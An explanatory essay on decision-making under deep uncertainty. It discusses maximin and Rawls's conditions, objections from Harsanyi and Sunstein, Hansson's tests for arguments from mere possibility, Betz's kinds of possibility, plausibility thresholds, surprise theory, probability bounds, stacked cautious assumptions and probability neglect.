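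Gardiner's principle is that people should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. His everyday example, buying insurance, fits two of the conditions well, since the premium is small and losing an uninsured house could be ruinous. But insurers usually have good statistics on fires, and buying insurance would still be sensible if customers saw those statistics. So the lack of probabilities can't be what justifies the purchase.

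Rawls seems to have come to a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he later said that the condition about probabilities plays a minor role and that the other two are crucial. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends the related position that giving extra attention to bad outcomes, even when their probabilities are known, is a better basis for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities.

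Gardiner thinks a reasonable case can be made that climate change meets the conditions. The climate system is so complex that the size, distribution and timing of the damage are uncertain, and the damage may be catastrophic. Stabilizing emissions, though expensive in absolute terms, is said to be manageable for the world economy. Sunstein objects to this last point because he thinks it implausible that governments should care very little about the costs. Following maximin would require heavy spending immediately, which would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment.

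Gardiner and Sunstein are partly talking about different policies, since Gardiner is discussing the cost of stabilizing emissions and Sunstein the cost of doing everything possible to eliminate the worst case. Sunstein notes that each further precaution can achieve less and cost more. The first cuts in emissions could therefore meet Rawls's conditions even if the last ones would not, so it makes more sense to apply the conditions to each further step than to climate policy as a whole.

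Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, observe that support is growing for precautionary principles that deal specifically with possible catastrophes. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about central cases, and offers practices from navigation as a better match. This is mainly an objection to calling the principle the core of precaution, so someone could accept it and still think the principle gives good advice when its conditions hold.

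### Equal best cases

Jon Elster proposed a simpler condition in a 1983 discussion of nuclear power, which Sunstein also quotes. He thought maximin was appropriate when people can identify the worst cases and the options have the same best consequences. If two energy policies could both bring cheap and plentiful electricity, but only one could bring a meltdown, choosing the other gives up nothing in the best case.

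The Hurwicz criterion gives the same answer. If the best outcomes are equal, the option with the better worst case scores higher at every level of optimism α below 1.

Options with equal best cases can still differ in the outcomes in between, so equal best cases are not quite enough to let the worst case decide. Suppose option A yields 10 in 99 states and 0 in the last, while option B yields 10 in one state and 1 in the other 99. Both have a best case of 10, and B has the better worst case, but B yields far less than A in nearly every state. Elster's condition works well when the options also have similar outcomes in the states where no disaster occurs.

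Whether the worst case should settle the choice also depends on which options the chooser compares. Elster set aside solar, wind and water power as too doubtful to be more than "interesting side options", a judgment that looks badly dated. Sunstein asks what implicit probability judgment lay behind it. Elster recommended maximin because he thought the probabilities were unavailable, but he seems to have relied on a rough estimate of them in deciding which energy sources to take seriously.

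### Harsanyi's two jobs

The economist John Harsanyi rejected maximin altogether. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but taking it means flying there, and the plane might crash.

| | The plane crashes | The plane doesn't crash |
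|---|---|---|
| New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Chicago job | Dead | Excellent job, alive |

Maximin selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. Harsanyi calls this highly irrational and adds that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. Harsanyi has to assume that the New York job carries no chance of an early death, because otherwise both options would have the same worst case and maximin would not favor either.

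The example is convincing because we know that crashes are rare. Harsanyi concludes that you should go to Chicago if you assign "a low enough probability" to an accident. Suppose dying would be 100,000 times as bad as getting the better job would be good. By the formula above, flying is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 100,000, and a passenger on a scheduled flight can be confident that it is. Like Schwarz's plastic bag example, this one assumes we have information that we lack under uncertainty. It also doesn't meet Rawls's condition about gains, since the traveler wants the Chicago job very much.

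The objection seems weaker when we don't know the odds. Suppose the only way to get to Chicago is on an experimental aircraft of a new design, and nobody can say whether it will crash once in a million flights or once in three. Many people would then stay in New York, and it is hard to call them irrational.

Harsanyi's second argument doesn't depend on the example. Like Savage, he thinks people's choices imply probabilities. He argues that someone who follows maximin acts as though the worst outcome is certain or nearly certain, which is usually unjustified.

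A single cautious choice implies much less than this. The traveler who refuses the experimental flight is acting only as though the chance of a crash is above about 1 in 100,000. The traveler would be acting as though a crash is nearly certain only if they would refuse however good the Chicago job was, and Rawls's conditions exclude people who care that much about the gains.

Also, no single set of probabilities can explain all of a maximin chooser's decisions. Suppose the chooser is offered a bet that gains $40 if a law passes and loses $1 if it fails, and later a bet that gains $40 if the law fails and loses $1 if it passes. The chooser refuses both. To explain the first refusal in Harsanyi's way, we would have to assume that the law is almost certain to fail, and to explain the second, that it is almost certain to pass.

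Harsanyi could fairly reply that this makes the chooser look worse, because taking both bets would have gained $39 for certain. A maximin chooser would accept both bets as a package, since even the package's worst case is a gain, but misses that gain by considering each bet separately. This is a serious practical problem, because people rarely face all their choices at once.

Harsanyi also claims that maximin gives reasonable advice only when its results are about as good as those of maximizing expected value. The formula partly supports him, since Rawls's conditions about gains and losses make the threshold very low. But the chooser needs a number for p to compare expected values. Rawls's conditions can justify the cautious choice for someone who has no defensible estimate of p and knows only that the threshold is very low.

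### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under uncertainty, from what he regards as the weakest to the strongest. The first is that the argument for maximin is trivial. People should obviously pay $1 to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe, and they don't need a theory to know that. Disputed policies are rarely like this. A government could reduce the danger of every future pandemic by requiring people to stay at home indefinitely, but that would do enormous harm.

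This objection is fair when a precaution costs nothing, but a precaution can also have a moderate cost. Someone who can pay $500 without much hardship might still want a reason to do so when nobody can give the probability of the disaster. Rawls's conditions supply that reason, though they don't justify a precaution that would ruin the person. Sunstein is right that anyone who wants maximin to cover ruinous precautions must abandon the condition about gains and find another argument.

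The next objection is that maximin makes sense only for someone who is infinitely risk-averse, meaning someone who would give up any amount of expected value to avoid even the smallest chance of loss. The economist Richard Musgrave made this criticism of Rawls in 1974. Sunstein illustrates it with two options. The first has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second, which almost nobody would want.

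Sunstein replies that the illustration gives the probabilities, while the case for maximin applies when they are unknown. He accepts that the objection can work under bounded uncertainty, such as when officials know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%. Maximin could still require them to eliminate that risk at great expense.

His reply is correct, but it doesn't answer a similar objection. In *The ignorant observer*, Gajdos and Kandil (2007) say that Rawls assumes an extreme aversion to uncertainty. They also object to Harsanyi, who treats not knowing one's place in society as having an equal chance of being anyone in it. They say this amounts to assuming that people are neutral toward uncertainty, and that neither attitude follows from being rational.

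Gajdos and Kandil derive a rule that allows for attitudes between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. It scores a social arrangement by θ times the welfare of the worst-off person plus (1 − θ) times the average welfare, where θ ranges from 0 (Harsanyi's view) to 1 (Rawls's). Suppose one arrangement gives two people welfare of 7 and 6, and another gives them 15 and 5. The first scores 6.5 − 0.5θ and the second scores 10 − 5θ, so the first is better only if θ is above 7/9, or about 0.78. A person can therefore be quite averse to uncertainty and still choose the second arrangement, despite its lower minimum.

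The Stanford Encyclopedia defends Rawls without assuming that people have an extreme attitude to risk. His choosers do not know how they feel about risk, and even someone who turns out to love gambling would want to avoid being born into a society that forbids it. The choice is also permanent, so they could not recover from a bad result. That permanence supports caution about outcomes that would take away most of a person's later choices, and the argument from ruin builds on the same idea. But it gives much less support to caution about losses that people can make up later.

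The third objection Sunstein considers is that uncertainty doesn't exist, which he rejects for the reasons he gives against Friedman. He thinks the last objection, that pure uncertainty is rare, is the strongest, and his only reply is that exotic cases do arise.

Even a wide range of probabilities can justify a lot of precaution without maximin. Sunstein suggests that regulators might put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from a pandemic or climate change above 2% and below 30%. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a program would certainly prevent it. Wherever the chance falls in that range, the program is worth buying for less than $20 billion and not worth buying for more than $300 billion. Between those prices, the range doesn't settle the choice, and it makes sense to ask how well the society could bear the catastrophe and how much it would miss the money. Sunstein's earlier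 article *Maximin* also includes cases in which conventional cost-benefit analysis may already support eliminating the worst outcome, because it is very bad and not improbable.

### How much worse, and at what cost

Sunstein proposes asking two questions before following maximin: how bad is the worst case compared with the other bad outcomes, and what would be lost by avoiding it? He thinks regulators can often answer both without knowing the probabilities.

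In his example, one option has a best case of 10 and a worst case of −5, and another has a best case of 15 and a worst case of −6. Maximin selects the first, which improves the worst case by only 1 and gives up 5 in the best case. If a single event decides whether both options go well or badly, g is 5 and L is 1, so the second option has the higher expected value if the chance of the bad result is below 5/6 (about 83%). The Hurwicz criterion also selects the second option for any α above 1/6, so only a very pessimistic person would choose the first.

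The difference between −5 and −6 might matter more than it appears to, however. Sunstein says maximin is much more attractive if that difference is a matter of life and death. Suppose it is, and the loss should therefore count as 500 rather than 1. The bolder option is then better only if the chance of the bad result is below 5/505, or about 1%, so a chooser who knows nothing about the probabilities should probably take the safer option.

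The answers to these questions support boldness even more clearly in Sunstein's regulatory example. Compared with a ban, allowing a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin leads to a ban, but allowing the technology has the higher expected value unless the chance of the loss is above 99.5%. Sunstein suggests that maximax may be the better rule when two options have roughly equal downsides and one has a far better upside. A large country can easily absorb a $10 million loss, but a small town that bore all of it might not.

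To answer the two questions, people have to judge which outcome is worse and by how much. Sunstein admits that this may not be possible, for example when comparing the deaths from a pandemic with the cost of a huge effort to control it. In Hansson's terms this is uncertainty of values, and the method doesn't help much with it.

Artificial intelligence is one of Sunstein's recurring examples. He asks on what basis anyone could put the chance of horrific harm from it within 50 years at 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He also warns that eliminating its worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Even so, he considers strong protective measures reasonable if the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

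Sunstein adds that if we end up taking too many precautions, "so be it". That is hard to reconcile with his second question, because the cost of too many precautions is part of what would be lost. He illustrates the problem himself with an imagined society that faces anywhere from 10 to 1,000 potential catastrophes of unknown probability, and other hazards that are less severe but in some cases 90% likely. If the society spends its money on eliminating the catastrophes, it may have none left for the hazards that will probably happen.

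Suppose, for instance, a government has $100 billion to spend on safety, and preventing each of 20 possible catastrophes would cost $5 billion. Any one program would leave it with $95 billion, so it might say each time that it has little to lose, but 20 such decisions would use up the whole budget. Officials therefore need to apply the condition about gains to all the precautions that the same reasoning would require, taken together.

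A precaution can also have a bad worst case. Sunstein notes that strict regulation of genetically modified food might deprive very poor people of a cheap source of nutrition. Once that outcome is included, it is no longer obvious which option maximin favors.

One way to limit the worst-case rule is to use it only to reject options whose worst case is intolerable, and to choose among the rest on other grounds. Sunstein cites research by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer (1992), who found that most people choosing how to distribute goods wanted to maximize average welfare as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. Those choices were about sharing goods rather than preventing disasters, so they support a similar rule about hazards only indirectly.

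In Hansson's table of storage methods, a floor of −150 would rule out Method 2, whose worst case is −900, and leave Methods 1 and 3. The ten-unit difference between their worst cases would no longer decide which to choose. Method 3 can have the higher expected value only if the chance of a geological catastrophe is above 1 in 6, so officials who are confident that it is lower can choose Method 1 without estimating anything else. Somebody still has to set the floor, and if every option could fall below it, the rule doesn't help.

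## Which possibilities count, and how unreasonable assumptions are screened out

An analyst can make a worst case worse by adding more misfortunes. A planner who expects a river to flood a town can add that the water knocks out the power and the hospital's generator then fails, all during an epidemic. Maximin sets no limit on these additions. A floor of the kind that ruled out Method 2 doesn't help either, because with enough imagination the planner could think of an outcome below it for any option. If every option could end in the destruction of humanity, they all have the same worst case and maximin cannot rank them. The analyst therefore needs a way to decide which outcomes to admit.

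### Arguments from mere possibility

Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that draws a conclusion about an option solely from what the option could lead to. The negative version has this form:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B would be bad.
3. So we should not do A.

In the positive version, B would be good, so we should do A. An opponent of nanotechnology might argue that it could lead to new means of mind control, and an enthusiast might argue that it could lead to devices that clear blocked arteries.

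People often try to strengthen an argument from mere possibility when others resist it. In Hansson's example, a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill replies that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. The other speaker answers that about half of smokers die prematurely from smoking, and this probability defeats the comparison. Under great uncertainty nobody can supply a probability, so the argument has to be judged without one.

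An appeal to a mere possibility is sometimes persuasive. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. Hansson thinks it would be reasonable to heed the warning, even though there is no reason to believe the pistol is loaded. He contrasts this with an argument for stopping research on tiny devices that carry drugs to an organ because they may prove toxic after years of use. The second argument is much less persuasive because the devices may also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, while pulling the trigger has no comparable potential benefit.

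But people can construct an unlimited number of these arguments. Small causes can have enormous effects, so almost any action, or even doing nothing, could set off conflicts that end in a war. Hansson recommends leaving the war out of the decision unless there is some reason to find it more credible under one option than under another.

When many possibilities are available, people can make the mistake of considering only those that somebody happens to have mentioned, or of selecting those that support a view they already hold. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, by the philosopher Gregor Betz (2016), gives a real example of the second mistake. In 2015 the German government had an auditor check whether energy companies had set aside enough money to dismantle their nuclear plants. The auditor estimated the cost at 29.9 to 77.4 billion euros, depending on the scenario, and the companies had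 set aside 38.3 billion. The responsible minister interpreted the report as showing that the reserves were sufficient. They were sufficient at the low end of the range, but fell 39.1 billion short in the worst scenario.

### Hansson's two tests

Hansson proposes two tests for a mere possibility argument. In one, the test of alternative effects, we look for an opposite effect of the same option. If that effect is at least as plausible and important as the original one, the argument fails.

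One fear is that nanotechnology will produce brain implants for controlling people's behavior. The same technology might produce implants that let disabled people move and feel again, so anyone who relies on the fear has to explain why it should count for more than this possible benefit. Hansson also considers insect-sized flying robots, which an army could use either for attacks or to gather intelligence. If countries that can observe each other reliably are less likely to go to war, the robots might help keep the peace. A critic could answer that terrorists might use them too. But the robots might also make it much harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves this dispute open because he wants the test to make people examine the assumptions on both sides.

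The opposite effect reverses the conclusion only if it matters more than the original one. If they matter equally, the two arguments cancel.

The test of alternative causes asks whether something equally bad is just as plausible without the option. If it is, the danger is no reason to reject the option. By this test, the "nano divide" that critics warned of, between people with and without access to nanotechnology, is no reason to reject nanotechnology. The world already has such divides in sanitation, food technology and medicine, and any useful new technology could create another, including whatever was funded instead. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might provide cheap desalination, but so might biotechnology or something else. Without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do it, the hope supports research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular.

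The warning about the pistol passes both tests. Pulling the trigger has no possible benefit that matters as much as the visitor's life, and he is not equally likely to get shot if he puts the gun down.

The tests have a weakness that comes from how Hansson defines "no less plausible". He treats two effects as equally plausible if we cannot tell which is more plausible. This keeps probabilities out of the argument, but it also makes a danger easier to cancel when people know less. If someone fears that a new chemical will harm unborn children, others could reply that, for all anyone knows, it will protect them. Once an animal study has found birth defects, that reply fails, because the harm is now more plausible than the benefit. In practice, the tests mostly remove dangers that have no particular evidence behind them.

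That seems to count against Hansson's own view that people could reasonably reject an altered earthworm for fear of harm nobody had been able to think of, since the worm could also bring unforeseen benefits. His answer would have to come from some criteria he gave in 1996 for taking unknown consequences seriously: novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with a complex system that is in balance. The worm meets all of them, because it is new, would spread without limit, could not be recalled, and would alter soils that already support life. A random change to something that works is more likely to damage it than to improve it, so the unknown harms and benefits don't cancel out.

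In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz (2016) argues that setting one possible disaster against another gives only a weak and preliminary argument, since each side looks at only some of the effects of each option. He suggests such arguments may be useful as steps toward a fuller one. That seems right, and it means that an outcome can pass both tests and still need further scrutiny.

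### What it takes to call an outcome possible

"Possible" has two meanings. An outcome is a real possibility if it could actually happen, and an epistemic possibility if it is consistent with what we know. Suppose a letter on your desk contains a job offer. A rejection is no longer a real possibility, but it remains an epistemic one until you open the letter. Betz argues that decision-makers can only work with epistemic possibility, because to judge that something is really possible, we would have to know that it is consistent with our knowledge and that our knowledge of the matter is complete.

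Betz calls an epistemic possibility "verified" when someone has shown that it is consistent with current knowledge, and "falsified" when someone has shown that current knowledge excludes it. A verified possibility will not necessarily happen. Many outcomes that people have described have been neither verified nor falsified.

| Status of the outcome | What a decision-maker can infer |
|---|---|
| Verified | A plan that ignores it leaves out a known possibility |
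| Falsified | The plan can ignore it, provided that current knowledge is correct |
| Described, but neither verified nor falsified | Nobody can rule it out, and nobody has established that it could happen |
| Not yet described | No table can include it, so refuting every known danger does not prove safety |

Without these distinctions, an analyst who has to justify a worst case must choose between two flawed approaches, which Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, calls modal inductivism and modal falsificationism. An inductivist counts an outcome as possible only after someone has shown that it is, and so may overlook a disaster that nobody has studied. A falsificationist counts every outcome that nobody has ruled out, and so accepts many wild speculations, especially when little is known.

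The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, made the inductivist mistake in 2001, when it based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on model simulations. According to Betz, scientists already knew that those models left out an important mechanism, the melting of the polar ice sheets. The top of the range was therefore only the worst case the models could produce, and a larger rise was possible. The panel later added upper limits that did not depend only on the models.

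It is also an error to treat an outcome as impossible merely because every known account of how it could happen has failed. Betz finds this error in the official argument that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could not create a black hole that swallows the Earth. He presumes that the collider is safe, but objects that physicists may not have thought of every way such a black hole could form and survive.

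Betz responds to the dilemma by reporting the status of each outcome instead of dividing outcomes into possible and impossible. This is more honest, but Betz (2010) acknowledges in *What's the worst case?* that the standard decision rules may no longer apply. Hansson's storage table shows why. Suppose geologists have verified that a geological catastrophe could happen, while human intrusion is neither verified nor falsified. The worst verified cases for Methods 1, 2 and 3 are −100, −700 and −50, so maximin selects Method 3. If we also count outcomes that nobody has ruled out, the worst cases are −100, −900 and −110, and maximin selects Method 1. Betz's scheme explains why the two selections differ, but officials still have to decide how much protection to provide against a danger that nobody has verified.

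There is also a dispute about what verification requires. Betz holds that an outcome is possible only if it is consistent with everything we know. A simulation cannot establish this by itself, because climate models contain simplifications that scientists know are false. He applies the same objection to models of energy systems and the economy, and concedes that it looks devastating for much of current scenario analysis.

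Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, thinks this standard is too strict and does not fit what climate scientists do. He examines a 2016 study in which Robert DeConto and David Pollard used a simulation to support the possibility that Antarctica would add more than a meter to sea levels by 2100. Part of that rise would come from collapsing ice cliffs. Floating ice shelves hold back some of the ice on land, and if warming destroys them, it could expose tall cliffs that collapse under their own weight and expose more cliffs behind them. Katzav argues that scientists accept such possibilities without first showing that they fit everything known. On his definition, an outcome is possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that at least roughly represents how that part of the world works.

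This is still stricter than counting as possible anything that nobody has refuted. Katzav also finds that a little evidence is not generally enough for scientists to call something possible. In one of his cases, scientists studying when the present warm period between ice ages will end did not assert a possibility merely because some evidence pointed to it.

Katzav's definition fits scientific practice better, but his cases come from research where it was too early to accept or reject the hypotheses. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall has a different problem. It would be sensible to design the wall so that a later generation can raise it, and to spend less now on protection against the extra meter than on protection against a rise that researchers have established more firmly.

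### The plausibility threshold

Most philosophers who defend a precautionary principle use a plausibility threshold, a test that a possibility must pass before it justifies precautions. Gardiner requires outcomes to be "realistic" in some appropriate sense, so that only credible threats count. The climate ethicist Henry Shue calls his version an "anti-paranoia requirement". Laws and emergency plans contain similar tests, such as the American requirement for "credible scientific evidence" and the British "reasonable worst case".

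Gardiner's threshold seems to conflict with another of his conditions. He recommends maximin when people lack information about probabilities or have reason to discount it sharply. But calling an outcome unrealistic seems to mean that its probability is very low, so people who can exclude an invasion from Mars apparently know something about probabilities.

Defenders of the principle can best reply that the probabilities are unclear rather than absent. Any evidence that a threat is realistic also gives some indication of how likely it is. This may be a range as wide as 0.001% to 10%, which is of little use for calculating an expected value but is enough to distinguish the threat from a fantasy. On this view, people should include a threat in the analysis when there are good grounds for taking it seriously, and then plan for the upper end of the realistic range.

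A threat must also meet the threshold however bad its outcome would be. Otherwise, someone who fears that 5G masts will damage everyone's health could make up for a lack of evidence by describing more damage. Severity matters only after a threat has met the threshold, when precautions against a worse outcome require less evidence.

This answer resolves the apparent contradiction, but people still have to combine what the evidence indicates with how much they trust it. The obvious method is to multiply. If a study estimates a 10% chance of harm and has a 50% chance of being sound, the result is 5%. The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson object that multiplying makes people less cautious the less they trust their evidence, when doubt should make them more cautious. A defender of multiplying can reply that Carter and Peterson are thinking of a different outcome. Doubt about a forecast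 that the sea will rise by at most 1 meter is a reason to consider a rise of 2 meters. But if the evidence for a 2-meter rise turns out to be shaky, that rise is less plausible than it seemed.

That reply works only when the evidence is the sole reason to fear the outcome. If a single study suggests that a food additive causes cancer, and the study is flawed, there may be little left to worry about. It fails when the danger could be real even if the evidence is wrong. Suppose a model gives an 18% chance that an ice sheet has become unstable, and scientists think there is a 50% chance that the model is sound. Multiplying gives 9%. But the ice sheet might be unstable even if the model is unsound. If the chance in that case is 30%, the total is:

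0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 30% = 24%

Doubting the model has raised the probability without changing the outcome, so Carter and Peterson are right about evidence that a danger is small. *Evaluating the Uncertainties* (Hansson 2016) compares a prominent American prediction from 1975 with what happened later. The 1975 study predicted that nuclear reactors would suffer core damage once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's reactors have since had ten such accidents in about 15,000 years, or one in 1,500. Someone in 1975 who thought the study only half likely to be sound, and therefore halved its estimated probability, would have moved further from the truth.

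What a threshold excludes also depends on how people describe the danger. Suppose officials ignore anything with a chance below 1 in 1,000 a year, and a dam could fail in ten separate ways, each with a chance of 1 in 2,000. They would dismiss all ten, although the chance that the dam fails is about 1 in 200. They should apply the threshold to the dam's failure as a whole. Even then, a small difference in probability can determine whether an outcome decides the choice or is ignored. Hansson rejects decision rules that always exclude the same type of information, because what people can safely disregard differs from one decision to another. A threshold is easier to defend if officials adjust it to how burdensome the precaution is. Checking whether a pistol is loaded takes a few seconds, so people need almost no evidence that it is loaded to justify checking.

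### Grading possibilities by surprise

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle developed a way to grade possibilities without giving them probabilities. Derbyshire (2026) argues in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* that risk analysts have wrongly neglected this method. People imagine how surprised they would be if each outcome happened, assuming they still saw the world as they do now. They might rate their surprise from 0, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to 10, for one that seems impossible. They choose the rating by considering what could prevent the outcome.

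Probabilities have to add up to 1, so adding a new possibility means taking some probability away from the others. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to anything, so a new possibility gets its own grade and the others keep theirs. Derbyshire illustrates the difference with someone who believes that an urn contains only red and black balls, and then draws a yellow one. If she gave yellow a probability of zero, the usual rule for updating probabilities cannot raise it, so she has to start again with a new list. She could have reserved some probability for "any other color", but she had no way of knowing how much. People also tend to reserve too little for such catch-all categories. For example, someone may give a lower chance of being late tomorrow than the sum of the chances they would give separately to oversleeping, getting stuck in traffic and running into a friend.

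To choose between options, people identify the gain and the loss that most attract their attention for each one, considering both size and surprise. In Derbyshire's example, an entrepreneur considering a $5,000 investment focuses on a loss of $10,000, with a surprise of about 3, and a gain of $25,000, with a surprise of about 4. The entrepreneur then compares this pair with the pairs for other investments. Like the Hurwicz criterion, this method uses one good and one bad outcome for each option, but it excludes extreme outcomes that are too hard to believe. Someone who only wants a plausibility threshold could simply apply maximin to all outcomes with a surprise of 7 or less.

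In a randomized trial that Derbyshire and his colleagues published in 2025, people who had to name surprising values gave more extreme answers than people who had to name "extreme, yet still probable" ones. Thinking about surprise therefore seems to widen the range that people consider, but the trial does not show that the wider range was more accurate.

Derbyshire also thinks the method might have led the British government to impose a strict quarantine earlier in 2020, and cites an estimate that acting a week sooner would have saved 23,000 lives. This claim is less convincing, because a government looking for the most striking losses would also have noticed the worst that a quarantine could do to the economy. Derbyshire suggests that concern about economic output may have caused the delay.

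Surprise has two more serious problems as a threshold. The grades are subjective, so if one planner gives a dam failure a 3 and another gives it an 8, the scale can't settle who is right. And Shackle's system grades "at least one of these will happen" only as surprising as the least surprising outcome in the group. Suppose a plant has 100 independent parts, each with a 1% chance of failing this year. The failure of any particular part would be surprising, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%, and the scale gives both the same grade. Where people have probabilities for the parts, they should use them.

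Grades of surprise can also fail to show how much somebody knows. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times would give both heads and tails a 0, and would do the same for the two possible results of an election they know nothing about. Giving each outcome a probability of one half wouldn't show the difference either. For forecasts of severe storms, *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026) proposes a scorecard that combines measures based on possibility, probability and categories of danger, because each can miss failures that the others reveal.

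### Bounds over every distribution

Analysts often choose a few extreme scenarios to represent everything that might happen. Betz objects that the extremes may not include the worst case. For example, a bridge might stand firm in light winds and in storms but sway dangerously at one speed in between. He criticizes Germany's grid regulator for planning the network's expansion around only four scenarios, since a plan that works in all four could still fail under a combination of conditions that none of them includes.

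An analyst can write down what people know and find the worst case among all the probability distributions that fit it, instead of picking scenarios. The simplest example is the Markov bound. If a loss is never negative and averages m, the chance that it reaches a is at most m/a. This is the bound that limited the component's chance of failure to 4%.

This discourages exaggeration, because making an imagined disaster 100 times larger makes the upper limit on its probability 100 times lower. Suppose a town's yearly losses from accidents average $1 million. The chance of losing $100 million or more in a year is then at most 1%, and the chance of losing $10 billion or more is at most 1 in 10,000.

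Additional facts can tighten the bound considerably. The engineer's 4% was too high to satisfy a regulator who tolerated only 1%. Suppose measurements now show that the standard deviation of the load, s, which measures how widely it varies around its average, is no more than 0.02. A result known as Cantelli's inequality then limits the chance that the load, X, reaches the threshold:

P(X ≥ a) ≤ s² / (s² + (a − m)²) = 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.2304) ≈ 0.17%

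The component passes. Nobody had to argue about whether the earlier worst case was too pessimistic, because the new measurement excluded it.

Assuming independence can matter just as much. Suppose a disaster requires two such parts to fail together, and the engineer knows only their average loads. If the parts fail independently, the chance of disaster is at most 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%. If their failures might be linked, the bound is still 4%. An engineer who assumes independence therefore lowers the bound by a factor of 25, and should have evidence for that assumption, such as separate power supplies.

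The method needs accurate facts, and for rare disasters the average is one of the hardest to get. Suppose the town could also suffer a loss of $100 billion with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year. This would add $10 million to the true yearly average, but there is a 99% chance that a century of records would include no such loss. A town that calculated m from such records would get a falsely reassuring bound. Curry (2019), a climate scientist, notes a similar limit on using ranges of probabilities, which require credible upper and lower bounds for the outcomes, including the worst case.

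### When cautious assumptions pile up

Assumptions that are each reasonable can also combine into an unreasonable worst case. To estimate the danger from a chemical, a regulator might multiply five numbers: the amount a factory releases, the fraction that reaches drinking water, how much water people drink, how many years they drink it, and the harm per dose. The regulator is unsure of all five and, to be careful, uses a high value for each.

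Suppose the factors are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. Suppose also that the logarithms have the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of each factor, the value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding, is 1.645σ above the middle of the curve. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the regulator's estimate is 5 × 1.645σ above the middle. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √5 × σ, because high values of some factors tend to offset low values of others. In standard deviations, the estimate is therefore at:

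(5 × 1.645σ) / (√5 × σ) = √5 × 1.645 ≈ 3.68

The regulator accepted a 5% chance of being too low on each factor, but the combined estimate has only about a 1 in 8,500 chance of being too low, which puts it close to the 99.99th percentile. With two factors, the combined estimate would be at the 99th percentile, and with ten, its chance of being too low would be about 1 in 10 million.

This can greatly inflate the estimate. If the 95th percentile of each factor is three times its median, the regulator's estimate is 3⁵ = 243 times the median of the product. The true 95th percentile of the product is only about 12 times the median. The regulator would have reached it by setting each factor at about its 77th percentile.

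Richard Belzer, an economist at the US Office of Management and Budget, complained in 1991 that regulators were exaggerating risks by stacking cautious assumptions in this way. His office reviews other agencies' regulations and examines their costs, so it had reason to welcome lower estimates of danger. That matters when judging his examples, but the arithmetic is correct if the factors are independent.

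The factors are often correlated. For example, people who drink the most water from a contaminated well may also have lived beside it the longest. If every pair of factors has a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the stacked estimate falls to about the 98th percentile. If the factors are perfectly correlated, it falls to exactly the 95th. A regulator who doesn't know how the factors are related therefore has some reason to keep the higher figure.

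Other arguments also support deliberate caution. An estimate that is too low may lead to deaths, while one that is too high may cost only money, though that money might have saved lives elsewhere. A calculation can also omit factors that would raise the result, such as other chemicals in the same water. A regulator who replaces each cautious value with the median will underestimate the average harm, because a few very high values in a lognormal distribution raise the average above the median. In the example, the average of the product is about three times its median.

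These are good reasons to choose a high figure, but they don't require the regulator to add caution at every step. The regulator can estimate the distribution of each factor as accurately as possible, combine them using whatever correlations the evidence supports, and then choose a percentile of the result. It can still choose the 99.99th percentile, but others can then see that choice and argue about whether the extra protection is worth the cost.

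## How fear and interested parties distort the worst case

Good methods for choosing a worst case don't help much if the people using them are too frightened to think about likelihood or stand to gain from a particular answer. Either problem can make a danger look larger or smaller than the evidence warrants.

### Probability neglect

When people can vividly picture a frightening outcome, they often respond to how bad it is and hardly at all to how likely it is, a reaction Sunstein calls "probability neglect."

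In his 2002 article *Probability Neglect*, he asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. Some students read only that the risk was of cancer. Others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful, and that it ate away at the internal organs. Within each group, some read that the chance was 1 in 1,000,000 and others that it was 1 in 100,000. These were their average answers, with the medians in parentheses:

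| Chance of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |

Removing a risk that is ten times as likely should be worth about ten times as much. When the risk was described plainly, the average value people placed on removing it rose 2.7 times and the median rose fourfold. When the description was gruesome, the average rose only 1.8 times and the median didn't change.

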